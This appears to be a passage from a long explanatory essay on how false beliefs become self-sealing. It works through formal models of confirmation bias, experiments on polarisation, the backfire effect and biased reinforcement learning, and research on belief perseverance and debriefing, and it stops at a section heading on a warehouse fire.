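Suppose she considers only two hypotheses and starts out thinking them equally likely. One is that the dog is dangerous and shows it, so it will be calm at half of their meetings. The other is that it is dangerous but biding its time, so it will be calm at 90% of them. Each calm meeting multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After ten calm meetings, Bayes' rule will make her 99.7% sure that the dog is biding its time. She will also have little reason to look for a third hypothesis, because a harmless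 dog that is calm at 95% of meetings behaves much like the one she expects to be calm at 90%.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't quite describe a growing fear. She was certain from the start that the dog was dangerous, and the calm meetings only changed her opinion of how it was dangerous. The reader who had raised the original objection also doubted that this was the full explanation. She found her own views easier to reconsider after a long, quiet camping trip, which a short list of hypotheses would not explain, and she suspected that some possibilities are too frightening to consider. That is one person's introspection, but it suggests why a true hypothesis might stay off the list even when someone else points it out.

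### Rabin and Schrag's model

Rabin and Schrag modelled this trap precisely more than twenty years before Alexander's essay. In their model, one of two hypotheses, A and B, is true, and the agent starts out thinking them equally likely. She then receives independent signals, each of which favours the true hypothesis with probability θ > 1/2. Once she leans towards one hypothesis, she has probability *q* of misreading each signal against it as a signal for it. She always reads supporting signals correctly. She doesn't know she misreads signals, and she applies Bayes' rule to what she thinks she saw.

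Suppose that B is true but she has come to lean towards A. A signal can seem to support A in two ways:

- It really does favour A, which happens with probability 1 − θ.
- It favours B and she misreads it, which happens with probability θ × *q*.

The probability that the next signal seems to support her false belief is therefore

(1 − θ) + qθ

Her error gains ground on average if this is more than one half. Rearranging gives qθ > θ − ½, and dividing by θ gives the threshold:

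q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

Rabin and Schrag prove that, at or below the threshold, an agent who leans the wrong way always eventually becomes nearly certain of the truth. Above it, she has a positive probability of ending up nearly certain of the falsehood, however many signals she receives.

If signals are right 60% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%. If she misreads 30% of contrary signals, 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 58% of all signals will seem to support her false belief. Over 50 signals, as long as she still favours that belief, she will count on average 29 for it and 21 against. Each signal in the lead multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a lead of eight gives odds of 1.5⁸, or roughly 25 to 1, in favour of the false belief. Someone who read the same 50 signals correctly would typically count 20 for it and 30 against, and would put the odds at about 58 to 1 against it.

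She could still recover through a run of contrary signals that she happens to read correctly, but the chance of this shrinks by a constant factor with each step of her lead. Her chance of ever returning to even odds is 72% with a lead of one and under 8% with a lead of eight. If she starts out neutral, she has about a 23% chance of ending up permanently wrong.

Better evidence helps in two ways, because it raises the threshold and also makes her less likely to start off in the wrong direction:

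| Signals that are right | Misreading rate above which an error can become permanent | Chance of permanent error if she misreads half of contrary signals |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 34% |
| 75% | 33% | 13% |
| 90% | 44% | 2% |

Weak evidence can make a false belief permanent for the same reason. Suppose signals are right only 55% of the time, and someone starts out 60% sure of a falsehood. If she misreads a third of contrary signals as support, there is nearly an 80% chance that she will never give it up. As the signals get closer to pure noise, almost any misreading is enough to keep her believing it. Rabin and Schrag themselves question whether people pay attention to feedback that weak.

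The model's assumption that the agent turns contrary signals into support may seem too strong, but Rabin and Schrag say they would expect similar results if she merely overlooked some of them. Her false belief would then tend to strengthen when 1 − θ, the rate of misleading signals, is greater than θ(1 − q), the rate of contrary signals that she notices. This means that q, the share of contrary signals she overlooks, must exceed 2 − 1/θ, which is double the threshold for misreading them as support. With signals that are right 60% of the time, she would have to overlook more than a third of the contrary ones. Someone who overlooks contrary evidence but never misreads it can therefore still grow more confident in a falsehood, because she counts the misleading signals in full.

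An outsider who knows about such an agent's bias can draw a different conclusion from her tally. If the bias is severe, most of her confirmations are weak evidence, since she would have seen them anyway, while the contrary signals she admits to are almost certainly real. In one of Rabin and Schrag's examples, signals are right 75% of the time and the agent misreads 95% of those that go against her belief. After counting four signals for her hypothesis and three against, she thinks it is three times as likely as the alternative, but an observer who knew about her bias would give it only a 39% chance. Such mixed tallies are rare when the bias is that strong, and across all cases her favoured hypothesis is still more likely to be right than wrong, though she is too sure of it. People who have recently changed their minds can instead be less sure than they should be, because they spent a long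 time misreading evidence that supported the view they now hold.

### Filing the verdict and losing the evidence

Rabin and Schrag assume that people misread signals at some rate, but don't explain why. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) offer a reason in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. In their model, some signals are clear and others are ambiguous. The agent interprets each ambiguous signal as soon as she sees it, in favour of whatever she currently thinks more likely. She stores only that interpretation, and later treats the signal as if it had been clear.

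Their worked example can be retold with two neighbours and a harmless dog. Each clearly friendly act doubles the odds that the dog is harmless, and each clearly hostile one halves them. Both neighbours see the same ten acts in the same order: three friendly, two hostile and five ambiguous, such as a long stare. Ambiguous acts are equally common in harmless and dangerous dogs, so both neighbours should ignore them. The clear acts include one more friendly act than hostile, so together they should double each neighbour's odds that the dog is harmless.

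| | Thinks the dog is harmless, before | After, if she ignores the ambiguous acts | After, if she resolves and stores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour | 75% | 86% | 99.5% |
| Second neighbour | 25% | 40% | 2% |

The second neighbour now remembers seven hostile acts and three friendly ones. She could honestly describe them to the first neighbour, who remembers eight friendly acts and two hostile ones.

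A false belief can last forever if the share of signals that are ambiguous is above 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is the probability that a clear signal is right. This condition has the same form as Rabin and Schrag's. In the example, *p* is two thirds, so the threshold is a quarter, and the ambiguous share was above it, at half of the acts.

It is reasonable to use a current belief to interpret an ambiguous signal when a decision can't wait. A person facing a staring dog has to decide now whether to cross the road, and her current belief is the best guide she has. Fryer and colleagues show that someone who cares mostly about the present can hardly do better. Her mistake is to keep treating her guess as evidence after she has made the decision. Someone who will face many such decisions, and who can remember only her interpretations, would do better to interpret ambiguous signals at random for a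 while. She would act wrongly more often at first, but her errors wouldn't be biased towards what she already believes.

In another version of the model, the agent estimates a quantity, such as how dangerous a dog is on a scale from 0 to 10. She first pulls each observation towards her current estimate and then averages the result with that estimate, so the estimate counts twice. When her prior is about as reliable as one observation, it keeps half of the total weight however many observations she makes. A walker who expects 9 and keeps meeting dogs that behave like a 1 will settle at about 5. Each meeting moves her towards the truth on average, but she never reaches it. Counting a prior twice can make someone surer that a dog is dangerous, but it cannot push her estimate of how dangerous the dog is beyond the prior. So a full reversal, where calm dogs make her more afraid, seems to require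 that she record each meeting as a verdict, such as "dangerous" or "hostile", and count the verdicts.

### Do people do this?

Fryer and colleagues tested their model online with 608 people, using a method from a 1979 study of opinions on capital punishment. Participants read six short research summaries on whether the death penalty deters murder and six on whether humans are causing climate change. They rated their own opinion before and after each set, and what each summary showed, on scales from −8 to 8.

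Prior opinions affected how people read the summaries. People at opposite ends of the opinion scale differed by about one to two points in how they rated a summary. This alone is consistent with Bayes' rule, since it can be reasonable to read an unclear report in the light of what one knows. The double counting should show up in the second set of opinions. The summaries were balanced overall, so they should have drawn people towards the middle. Instead, 23% of participants moved further from the middle on climate change and 31% on the death penalty, though some of them may just have answered a little differently the second time. Opinions became significantly more spread out on climate change, but not on the death penalty.

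The detailed results also fit neither model well. People mostly distorted the summaries that agreed with them, reading them as stronger than others did. They read the summaries that disagreed with them fairly accurately, which is the reverse of what Rabin and Schrag assume. Fryer and colleagues warn that they may have had too few participants to be sure of this pattern. They also accept that no experiment of this kind can rule out some richer form of Bayesian reasoning under which it would be rational for people's beliefs to move apart.

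Other experiments have had mixed results. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, studied how clients judge financial advisers, where first impressions are strong and the quality of advice is often unclear. Almost two thirds of participants made choices that fit a model of limited memory, in which people take unclear signals as confirming what they already believe. The cognitive scientist Seana Coulson and her co-authors gave people arguments on social and political topics, some one-sided and some mixed. People rated the arguments according to their existing opinions, but they did not then polarise, and their opinions changed roughly as Bayes' rule would predict. They had interpreted the evidence through their priors, but did not count those priors a second time when updating their opinions.

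### What the models need

In the formal models, an agent gets trapped in a false belief only when the evidence is ambiguous, her current belief determines how she interprets it, and she loses the original record. Rabin and Schrag expect a teacher's first impression of a pupil to affect how she marks an essay much more than how she marks a multiple-choice test. A dog that bites someone or sleeps through an entire visit similarly leaves little to interpret.

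The loss of the record is easier to overlook because it does no harm at the time. If the second neighbour had written "stared for ten seconds" in a notebook instead of "hostile", she could have decided just as quickly to cross the road. She could also have reread her entries later, noticed that half of them would fit either kind of dog, and recounted the rest. The notebook would not help if she had never considered that the dog might be harmless, because she would reread every entry with the same short list of hypotheses. But if that possibility occurred to her later, she would still have the evidence to test it. If she had recorded only her verdicts, she would have to collect new observations.

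## Do people favour evidence for what they already believe?

Rabin and Schrag, and later Fryer and colleagues, modelled an agent who interprets evidence as supporting what she already believes. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, but they use the same name for two other habits. The woman with the cold remedy could have any of the three. She chooses her tests badly if she takes the remedy for every cold. She misreads a result if her cold lasts three weeks and she decides it would have become pneumonia without the remedy. She weights results unevenly if she admits that the remedy failed, but loses less confidence in it than she would have gained from a quick recovery. The evidence is much better for some of these habits than for others, and she could have any of them without wanting the remedy to work.

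### Testing what one expects to fit

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they could write down other sets of three numbers, and he would tell them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt sure of it. An attempt might go like this:

| Numbers | Student's reason | Does it fit? |
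|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | They go up by two | Yes |
| 20-22-24 | Larger numbers that go up by two | Yes |
| 1-3-5 | Odd numbers that go up by two | Yes |

The student announces that the numbers must go up by two, but Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement.

Each of her sets fits both her rule and Wason's, so she would hear "yes" whichever rule was correct, and each answer had a likelihood ratio of 1. She could have tried 1-2-3 instead. It doesn't fit her rule, so a "yes" would have shown that her rule was wrong.

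Wason thought that people look for confirmation when they should be trying to prove themselves wrong. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied that the students were using a good method on a problem where it happens to fail. They called the method positive testing, in which people check cases they expect to fit their guess. Such a test can still show that the guess is wrong, because the case may not fit.

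Suppose 100 of the 1,000 plants in a garden attract a rare moth. The gardener guesses that the moth likes white flowers, but only 50 of the 100 white-flowered plants attract it. If she watches a white-flowered plant, which is a positive test of her guess, she has a 50% chance of seeing that she is wrong. If she watches one of the other 900 plants, her chance is under 6%, because only 50 of them attract the moth. The positive test is therefore about nine times as likely to correct her.

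Now suppose that all the white plants attract the moth and so do 300 others. She could watch white plants all summer without seeing anything that contradicts her guess, while a third of the other plants would show that it is wrong. Positive tests can't reveal her mistake because the true rule is broader than her guess and includes everything in it. Wason's task has the same structure, since every set of numbers that goes up by two is also in increasing order. The students would have done better to choose numbers at random, because three random numbers from 1 to 100 are in increasing order about 16% of the time and hardly ever go up by two.

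The woman with the cold remedy has the same problem. Every cold she treats is a positive test, and the test can't fail, because colds also clear up without treatment.

### Two studies of the death penalty

The best-known evidence that people interpret results in favour of their beliefs comes from the experiment whose method Fryer and colleagues borrowed. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued that people with strong opinions accept supporting evidence at face value and scrutinise contrary evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents. Each of these 48 students read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study used figures over time and the other compared different states, and the researchers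 varied which method went with which conclusion.

The students first saw a card giving a study's result. They then read about its methods and what critics had said, and rated the study from −8 to 8. The online appendix to a later paper, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reproduces their average ratings:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
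| How well done: study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Supporters rated the study on their own side about three points higher than the other one. Opponents rated both studies poorly, but they rated the one on their side about two points higher.

The students also reported how their views had changed. After seeing only the result card of the study that found no deterrence, supporters said they had moved 0.7 points against the death penalty. After reading about that study's methods and the criticisms of it, they reported a move of 0.7 points in favour. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points in favour overall, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points against. The two groups had read the same mixed evidence and apparently drifted further apart, which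 psychologists call *attitude polarisation*.

This would be a clear case of people turning contrary evidence into support, if the students were right about how their views had changed.

### Did their opinions move?

Lord and colleagues had asked the students how much their opinions had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, asked this too, but also compared people's opinions before and after the reading. People again rated evidence more highly when it supported their views, and again said that they had become more extreme about the death penalty, but their before and after answers showed no polarisation. People who said they had become more extreme didn't write especially strong essays either. On affirmative action, people didn't even report becoming more extreme.

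Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that a few people moved from a moderate opinion to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence. They distinguished this from a move from no opinion to a moderate one, which may only mean that someone has worked out what she thinks.

When asked how a study changed her opinion, a supporter who has just found fault with it might say that it made her more favourable, even if it didn't, because she wants to express her disagreement with it. Asking people for their opinion both before and after they read the study has its own problems. Someone who starts at the top of the scale has no room to become more extreme, and people chosen for their extreme answers will tend to give milder ones the second time, whatever they read in between.

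The 1979 experiment had no control group, which would have dealt with the second problem. Guess and Coppock (2018) added the comparison in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. When they gave 118 people one study on each side, as in 1979, they got the same results. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study on their side 3.2 points better conducted than the other, and opponents preferred theirs by 2.8. Both groups said they had become more extreme. But Guess and Coppock had also randomly assigned other people to read two studies in favour of the death penalty, two against, or other combinations, so they could measure the effect of the evidence.

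People shown studies on the death penalty moved towards the studies' conclusions or hardly moved at all. On a seven-point scale, each study against the death penalty lowered support among supporters by about a third of a point. Opponents barely responded to studies on either side. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, replacing two studies against the death penalty with two in favour would raise support by 0.68 points among supporters and by 0.23 among opponents.

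The other two experiments in the paper, on gun control and the minimum wage, also found no general backlash. For example, Democrats who saw videos arguing against a higher minimum wage lowered their preferred minimum wage by about $1.40 an hour, and Republicans who saw videos arguing for one raised theirs by about 80 cents. The appendix reports one hint of a backlash, on gun control, among people who said the issue didn't matter much to them. It is surprising to find a backlash in this group, and the effect disappears once the researchers correct for the number of comparisons they made.

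An average can hide a minority who moved the other way. Guess and Coppock therefore used a statistical method that estimates how different kinds of people respond. It estimated that 93% of participants moved towards supportive information. In a rerun for the errata, the figure was between 97.7% and 99.6%.

So the students of 1979 probably did judge the studies by their conclusions, but a supporter can think that a study is poor and still become slightly less sure. This is at most the resistant grade of self-sealing, because she gives the evidence less weight but does not count it in favour of her belief. Even real polarisation would not settle whether people had reasoned badly, since Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that it can follow from an unbiased evaluation.

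### The backfire effect

A related claim, that corrections can backfire, became famous after 2010, when the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published *When Corrections Fail*. They gave students mock news stories about Iraq, some of which ended with a report that investigators had found no weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely to agree that Iraq had had such weapons than conservatives who didn't, so it seemed to have strengthened their belief.

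The wording of the question may have mattered. Students were asked whether they agreed that Iraq had the weapons but Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them before American troops arrived. Someone who learns that nobody found any weapons can easily still agree with that statement, and the news might even remind them that the weapons could have been hidden.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They found none that backfired. On average, people moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own side. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that the backfire effect does not explain why political misperceptions last. He concluded that corrections usually help somewhat, but the benefit often fades, or people hear the false claim again from politicians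 and the media.

Most of these experiments used topics the researchers chose, which participants may not have cared much about. To address this, *Confronting Core Issues* asked participants which issues mattered most to them and used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against their positions. Some participants became more extreme, but only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. They may have been reacting to the insults rather than the evidence, so this is weak support for the idea that contrary facts strengthen political beliefs.

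### Learning more from outcomes that favour one's choice

Psychologists can measure uneven weighting more precisely when people learn from wins and losses. The usual model is a simpler relative of the one that Rescorla and Wagner proposed. A person keeps an estimate of how good each option is, and after each outcome she updates it:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

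The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between the outcome and what she expected. With a learning rate of 0.2, she moves her estimate a fifth of the way towards the latest outcome. An unbiased learner uses the same rate for good surprises and bad ones.

In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017), people chose repeatedly between two symbols, and each choice won or lost them a point. In the first experiment, 20 people saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose. They learned faster from outcomes that were better than expected than from outcomes that were worse. This could mean that they favoured evidence for their choice, or only that they paid more attention to good news.

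The second experiment separated these explanations by showing another 20 people both what their chosen symbol gave them and what the other symbol would have given them. They learned more from the other symbol's result when it lost than when it won, the opposite of what would happen if people simply learned more from good news. A model with one learning rate for outcomes that favoured the person's choice, and a lower one for outcomes that counted against it, explained their behaviour better than one that sorted outcomes into good and bad.

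*Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments in which people sometimes chose freely and sometimes had to take the option they were given. The bias appeared only after free choices. In *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, Palminteri and Lebreton (2022) found similar asymmetries across species and tasks, which suggests that the bias doesn't require complex beliefs, such as opinions about the death penalty.

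### A preference between identical options

Suppose two slot machines each pay out half the time. A payout counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the correct estimate for each machine is 0.5. A player starts with both estimates at 0.5 and picks machine A, but she also sees B's outcomes. Her learning rate is 0.3 for outcomes that favour her choice and 0.1 for outcomes that count against it.

In the first round, A pays and B doesn't. Both outcomes support her choice of A, so her estimate for A rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, and her estimate for B falls to 0.35. In the second round, B pays and A doesn't. Both outcomes go against her choice, so she uses the lower rate, and A falls only to 0.585 while B rises only to 0.415. Each machine has paid once in two rounds, but she prefers A.

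If she keeps choosing A, her estimate Q for it will settle where its average gains and losses cancel:

0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − Q) = 0.5 × 0.1 × Q, so Q = 0.75

For B the two rates change places:

0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − Q) = 0.5 × 0.3 × Q, so Q = 0.25

More experience won't remove this preference. After a thousand rounds of watching both A and B, she will still think, on average, that A pays three times as often as B.

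Her estimates do fluctuate. If they start at 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, four rounds in a row in which A fails and B succeeds would make her switch, and she would then become just as attached to B. A slower learner, with learning rates of 0.03 and 0.01, would need 41 such rounds in a row, so in practice she would never switch.

The bias can also keep her on the worse machine, even though she sees every payout she is missing and doesn't misread any of them. Her learning rates triple her estimate of A's odds of paying and cut her estimate of B's odds to a third, so B's true odds must be more than nine times A's before she will, on average, come to prefer it. If A pays half the time, B must pay more than 90% of the time.

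Palminteri and colleagues found signs that their participants favoured evidence for what they already believed. When two symbols each won half the time, the more biased participants settled more firmly on one of them. In another condition, one symbol won 83% of the time and the other 17%, and these rates swapped after 12 rounds. The more biased participants did worse after the swap, although they did as well as the others when the rates stayed the same.

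The slot-machine player would have the same trouble. An unbiased learner with a rate of 0.2 would need about three rounds to change her preference after the swap. A biased learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 would need about 11 of the 12 remaining rounds. The bias may help in other settings. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes how it exaggerates the difference between a good option and a slightly worse one, which could help people who choose erratically.

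Uneven learning rates could explain part of Alexander's difficulty with trapped priors. Even if a frightened woman's expectations colour what she feels, her fear should fall slowly towards the level dogs warrant. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* points out that it might not if she also learns more from experiences that match her expectations. Suppose half the dogs she meets warrant a fear of 1 out of 10 and half a fear of 5, an average of 3. If she learns three times as fast from the alarming dogs, her fear will settle at 4. Colouring slows her approach to that level but doesn't change where she settles. This could explain why a fear stops falling too early, but not why it would stay at 9.

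### Bias or habit?

The main rival explanation is that people tend to repeat their choices. Someone who learns equally from good and bad outcomes but habitually repeats her last choice will often stay with an option after it has failed. A researcher who ignores the habit will conclude that the person learned little from the failure.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, ran a similar task online, with 143 people in each version. They found the bias when their model left out habit, but not when it included a habit that builds up over several choices. They then reanalysed two published data sets, and the bias remained in one of them.

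Palminteri replied with *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022), which pooled data from nine experiments with 363 people in total. Allowing for habit made the bias smaller, but it remained overall and in most of the experiments.

The combined model can still mistake habit for bias, as Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran showed in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*. They simulated learners who had the habits of real participants but no bias, then fitted the model to the simulated choices. They found a false bias in nearly every experiment. In one common task, eliminating it took around 7,000 choices per person, even with the better of two fitting methods. Published experiments typically have 200 to 400.

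They therefore measured how much false bias to expect in each experiment and checked whether the real participants showed more. The participants did in five of the ten experiments, including the 2017 experiment that showed people both outcomes but not the one that showed only the chosen outcome. Across all ten, the learning rate was still about 0.1 higher for favourable outcomes than for unfavourable ones.

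I think this is the best current estimate of the size of the effect, and it is smaller than the gap in the slot-machine example. With rates of 0.25 and 0.15, the player's estimates for two identical machines would settle at about 0.63 and 0.38. She would still keep preferring one for no reason, but B could overtake A by paying about 74% of the time, instead of 90%.

It is also possible that people don't learn by keeping running estimates. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, question the assumption that a few such estimates both summarise a person's past rewards and drive her choices. If people rely on a richer memory of what happened, a model with two learning rates may describe their behaviour reasonably well without describing how they learn.

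### News from a liar

In the slot-machine example, the player knows what each machine did. Outside the laboratory, people often learn about outcomes from someone else, who may be wrong or lying. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, 204 people chose between machines that paid out 75% and 25% of the time. They didn't see whether they had won, but were told by one of three computer characters. Participants knew that one character always told the truth, one lied a quarter of the time and one lied half the time.

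A character who lies half the time is equally likely to say "You won" whether the player won or lost, so the player should ignore him. Yet when he told participants they had won, their odds of choosing the same machine again rose by a factor of about 1.8. When he told them they had lost, it had no detectable effect on their choice. Both kinds of report affected their choices when they came from the truthful character. A reported win multiplied the odds by about 6, and a reported loss divided them by about 3.5.

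The researchers had suspected that unreliable sources would make people more biased, because a person can believe the good news and dismiss the bad news as a lie. Their results support this only in part. The gap between learning from good news and learning from bad news was about the same size for all three characters, but for the two liars it was a larger share of how much people learned from them. Habit may explain part of this pattern too, since simulated people with a habit and no bias produced a weaker version of it. An ideal Bayesian learner would have learned slightly more from bad news.

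### Skill or luck

People are sometimes unsure whether an outcome reflects their own ability. Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, studied this with a game in which people had to hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen. During some stretches of the game, players succeeded if they hit close enough to the mole's centre, while during others success was random. Players weren't told which stretch they were in, and after each hit they had to say whether the result had come from skill or chance. The researchers analysed data from 51 players, after excluding those who did no better than guessing or always gave the same confidence rating.

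Players succeeded 56% of the time in the skill stretches and 50% of the time in the random ones. A success alone has a likelihood ratio of only 0.56 / 0.50, or 1.12, in favour of skill, so it should hardly have changed their judgement. But players said "skill" far more readily after a success, and "chance" after a failure. As a result, they were good at recognising skill after a success but bad at it after a failure. They were also overconfident when they blamed a failure on chance.

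Okamoto and colleagues compared two explanations and found some support for both. Players gave more weight to successes, much as Palminteri's participants had. They also misjudged the target, behaving on average as if it extended almost twice as far from its centre as it really did. When the researchers removed this misjudgement from their model, the model fitted the players' answers much worse. Removing the uneven weighting worsened the fit less.

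A player who thinks the target is bigger than it is will often get no reward for what she thinks is a good hit. If she were right about the target's size, she would have good reason to blame chance. But those failures are also her best evidence that the target is smaller than she thinks, and she can't learn that from them once she has blamed them on chance.

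## Why does a belief outlive the evidence that produced it?

A player who blames a missed mole on bad luck misjudges a real result. Psychologists have also studied people who learn that a result was fake. If a laboratory admits that it made up a patient's test result, her doctor should go back to whatever he believed before he saw it. In experiments, people often go only part of the way back. Psychologists use the term *belief perseverance* when a belief survives even after the believer learns that the evidence for it was worthless.

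### Real and fake suicide notes

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly to test their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters had set each score in advance. According to Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance*, a third of the participants heard that they had got 10 out of 25 right, a third 17 and a third 24. Guessing would give 12 or 13, so the lowest score suggested no ability.

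The experimenters then explained that they had assigned the scores at random. A perceptive participant and an unperceptive one were equally likely to get a 24, so the score had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have affected anyone's opinion of herself. But participants told they had done well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those told they had done badly.

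In the second experiment, observers watched the test and overheard both the score and the admission that the score was fake. They also kept much of their first impression of the test-taker. Vanity can't explain this, or why participants with low scores went on thinking badly of themselves.

### Firefighters who take risks

In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) tested whether the same thing happens with beliefs about the world. Stanford students read about one successful firefighter and one unsuccessful one, and saw each firefighter's answers to five questions that offered a risky option and a cautious one. Half the students saw answers in which the successful firefighter preferred risks, and the other half saw answers in which he preferred caution. Two cases are very weak evidence about firefighters in general, but the students drew strong conclusions from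 them.

In the first experiment, 60 students wrote a page explaining the pattern they had found. Forty of them then learned that the researchers had invented the pattern, assigned it at random, and did not know the true one. Everyone predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions. Ten other students, who had seen no cases, expected good firefighters to choose it 19 percentage points more often than bad ones. Students who knew their pattern was fake should have given much the same answer. Instead, those who had read about a successful risk-taker expected good firefighters to choose it 32 points more often, and those who had read about a successful cautious man expected them to choose it 6 points less often.

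The second experiment varied whether the students wrote an explanation. The table shows the same prediction, again as good firefighters' risky choices minus bad firefighters', in percentage points:

| | Successful firefighter took risks | Successful firefighter was cautious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not learn that the cases were fake | 42 | −39 | 81 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned they were fake | 37 | −31 | 68 |
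| Wrote nothing, then learned they were fake | 26 | −10 | 36 |

Learning the truth closed more than half of the gap for students who had only read the cases, but about a sixth of it for students who had also written an explanation.

Each group had only ten students. The study also had no group that wrote an explanation and never learned the truth, so the writing may have strengthened the belief at the start rather than protecting it later. Either way, the students who had explained the pattern ended up with a stronger belief that they had no grounds for.

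### A story that no longer needs the evidence

Anderson and colleagues think that people who notice a pattern look for a cause, and that the causal story they come up with soon stops depending on the evidence. Some students described a brave firefighter who saves a family while his timid colleague looks on, and others described a careful one who weighs the dangers while his reckless colleague rushes in and puts everyone at risk. Neither story relies on the two case histories, so each still sounds right after they turn out to be fake. In the first experiment, students who wrote a general story of this kind kept more of their belief than students who restated what the two men had chosen. The second experiment showed only a weak tendency in the same direction.

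Whoever wrote such a story could probably have written an equally good one for the opposite pattern. If so, their ability to explain this pattern is almost no evidence for it (the likelihood ratio is about 1). The students didn't seem to notice this. One who had read about the successful risk-taker warned the researchers that their experiment would fail because nobody could ever believe the opposite, although other students in the same experiment did.

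Anderson and colleagues grant that someone might reasonably keep part of a belief after learning that the evidence was fake, because a made-up case can remind them of a real firefighter or a real reason why caution helps. But the beliefs of their two groups of students shifted in opposite directions, so they can't both have become more accurate.

Another possible explanation is that the students distrusted the admission, since an experimenter who admits to one lie may be telling another. Anderson and colleagues looked for signs of this. In interviews afterwards, the students described the admission accurately and none expressed doubt about it, but they thought it had little to do with whether risk-takers make good firefighters. Distrust also doesn't explain why writing a page beforehand made such a difference, since both groups heard that the cases were fake.

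Selective memory is harder to rule out. A woman who hears that she scored 24 may remember noticing that a friend was unhappy. That memory is real, so she keeps it after learning that the score was fake, but a score of 10 would have reminded her of times she noticed nothing. Writing an explanation could bring back such memories as well as produce a story. However, the observers of the suicide-note test had much less to remember about the person they were watching, and few Stanford students probably knew many firefighters.

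The two accounts may differ mainly over where people get their arguments. Anderson, New and Speer (1985), in *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, proposed that a belief depends on which causal arguments come to mind most easily, whether from memory or imagination. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) reviews research that fits this proposal. People hold a discredited belief more strongly when they have more arguments for it and less strongly when they write an explanation for the alternative.

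Research on false memories also suggests that people can stop believing an event happened while still remembering it. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), 52% of participants came to believe in an event that never happened to them, and 13.8% reported remembering it. Immediately after the researchers told them the truth, only 6.8% still believed in the event, but 11% still reported a memory of it. In an earlier study, one participant accepted his father's word that he had never been in a hot air balloon, but said he could still picture the balloon.

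### What a disclosure has to include

If a causal explanation sustains the belief, telling participants only that the score was fake leaves that explanation in place. Ross and colleagues compared this approach, which they called outcome debriefing, with *process debriefing*, in which they also told participants about belief perseverance. The false impressions survived outcome debriefing but generally not process debriefing. A participant who knows that people tend to find explanations for fake scores has a reason to doubt her own explanation as well as the score.

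The same approach seems to work outside debriefing. *Effective mitigation* tested it on people who had read misinformation and then a retraction. Teaching them about the bias reduced perseverance, and so did presenting counter-speech, which argues against the retracted claim. *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024) followed up with new versions of both methods and a combination of the two.

A general warning may not correct a false belief if people can't tell which of their beliefs it applies to. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed people a video of a thief stealing a wallet, then asked leading questions that implied he had stolen a camera. About a week later, some people who had received an ordinary debriefing still said he had stolen a camera. A second study, with 439 people, tested a fuller debriefing that explained how memory errors arise. When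 this debriefing also told people that the camera was a false detail, the detail no longer had any effect.

The effects of a good debriefing usually last. *Debriefing works* (2023) reports that a week after a detailed debriefing about fake news stories, people found the debunked stories less believable than fake stories they had never seen, even though they were more likely to say they remembered the debunked ones. Children may be harder to correct. Greenspan and Loftus cite a study in which nearly 40% of schoolchildren still firmly endorsed a false memory, of choking on sweets or of being abducted by a UFO, after the researchers told them the truth.

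Feelings can also outlast a correction that people accept, so someone can still feel rejected after learning that nobody rejected her. In a dissertation by Stefanie Miketta, participants played a virtual ball game in which the other players appeared to leave them out. Miketta then gave them a debriefing that researchers had thought especially effective, but it did not improve their mood, and some effects lasted for hours.

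### The warehouse fire

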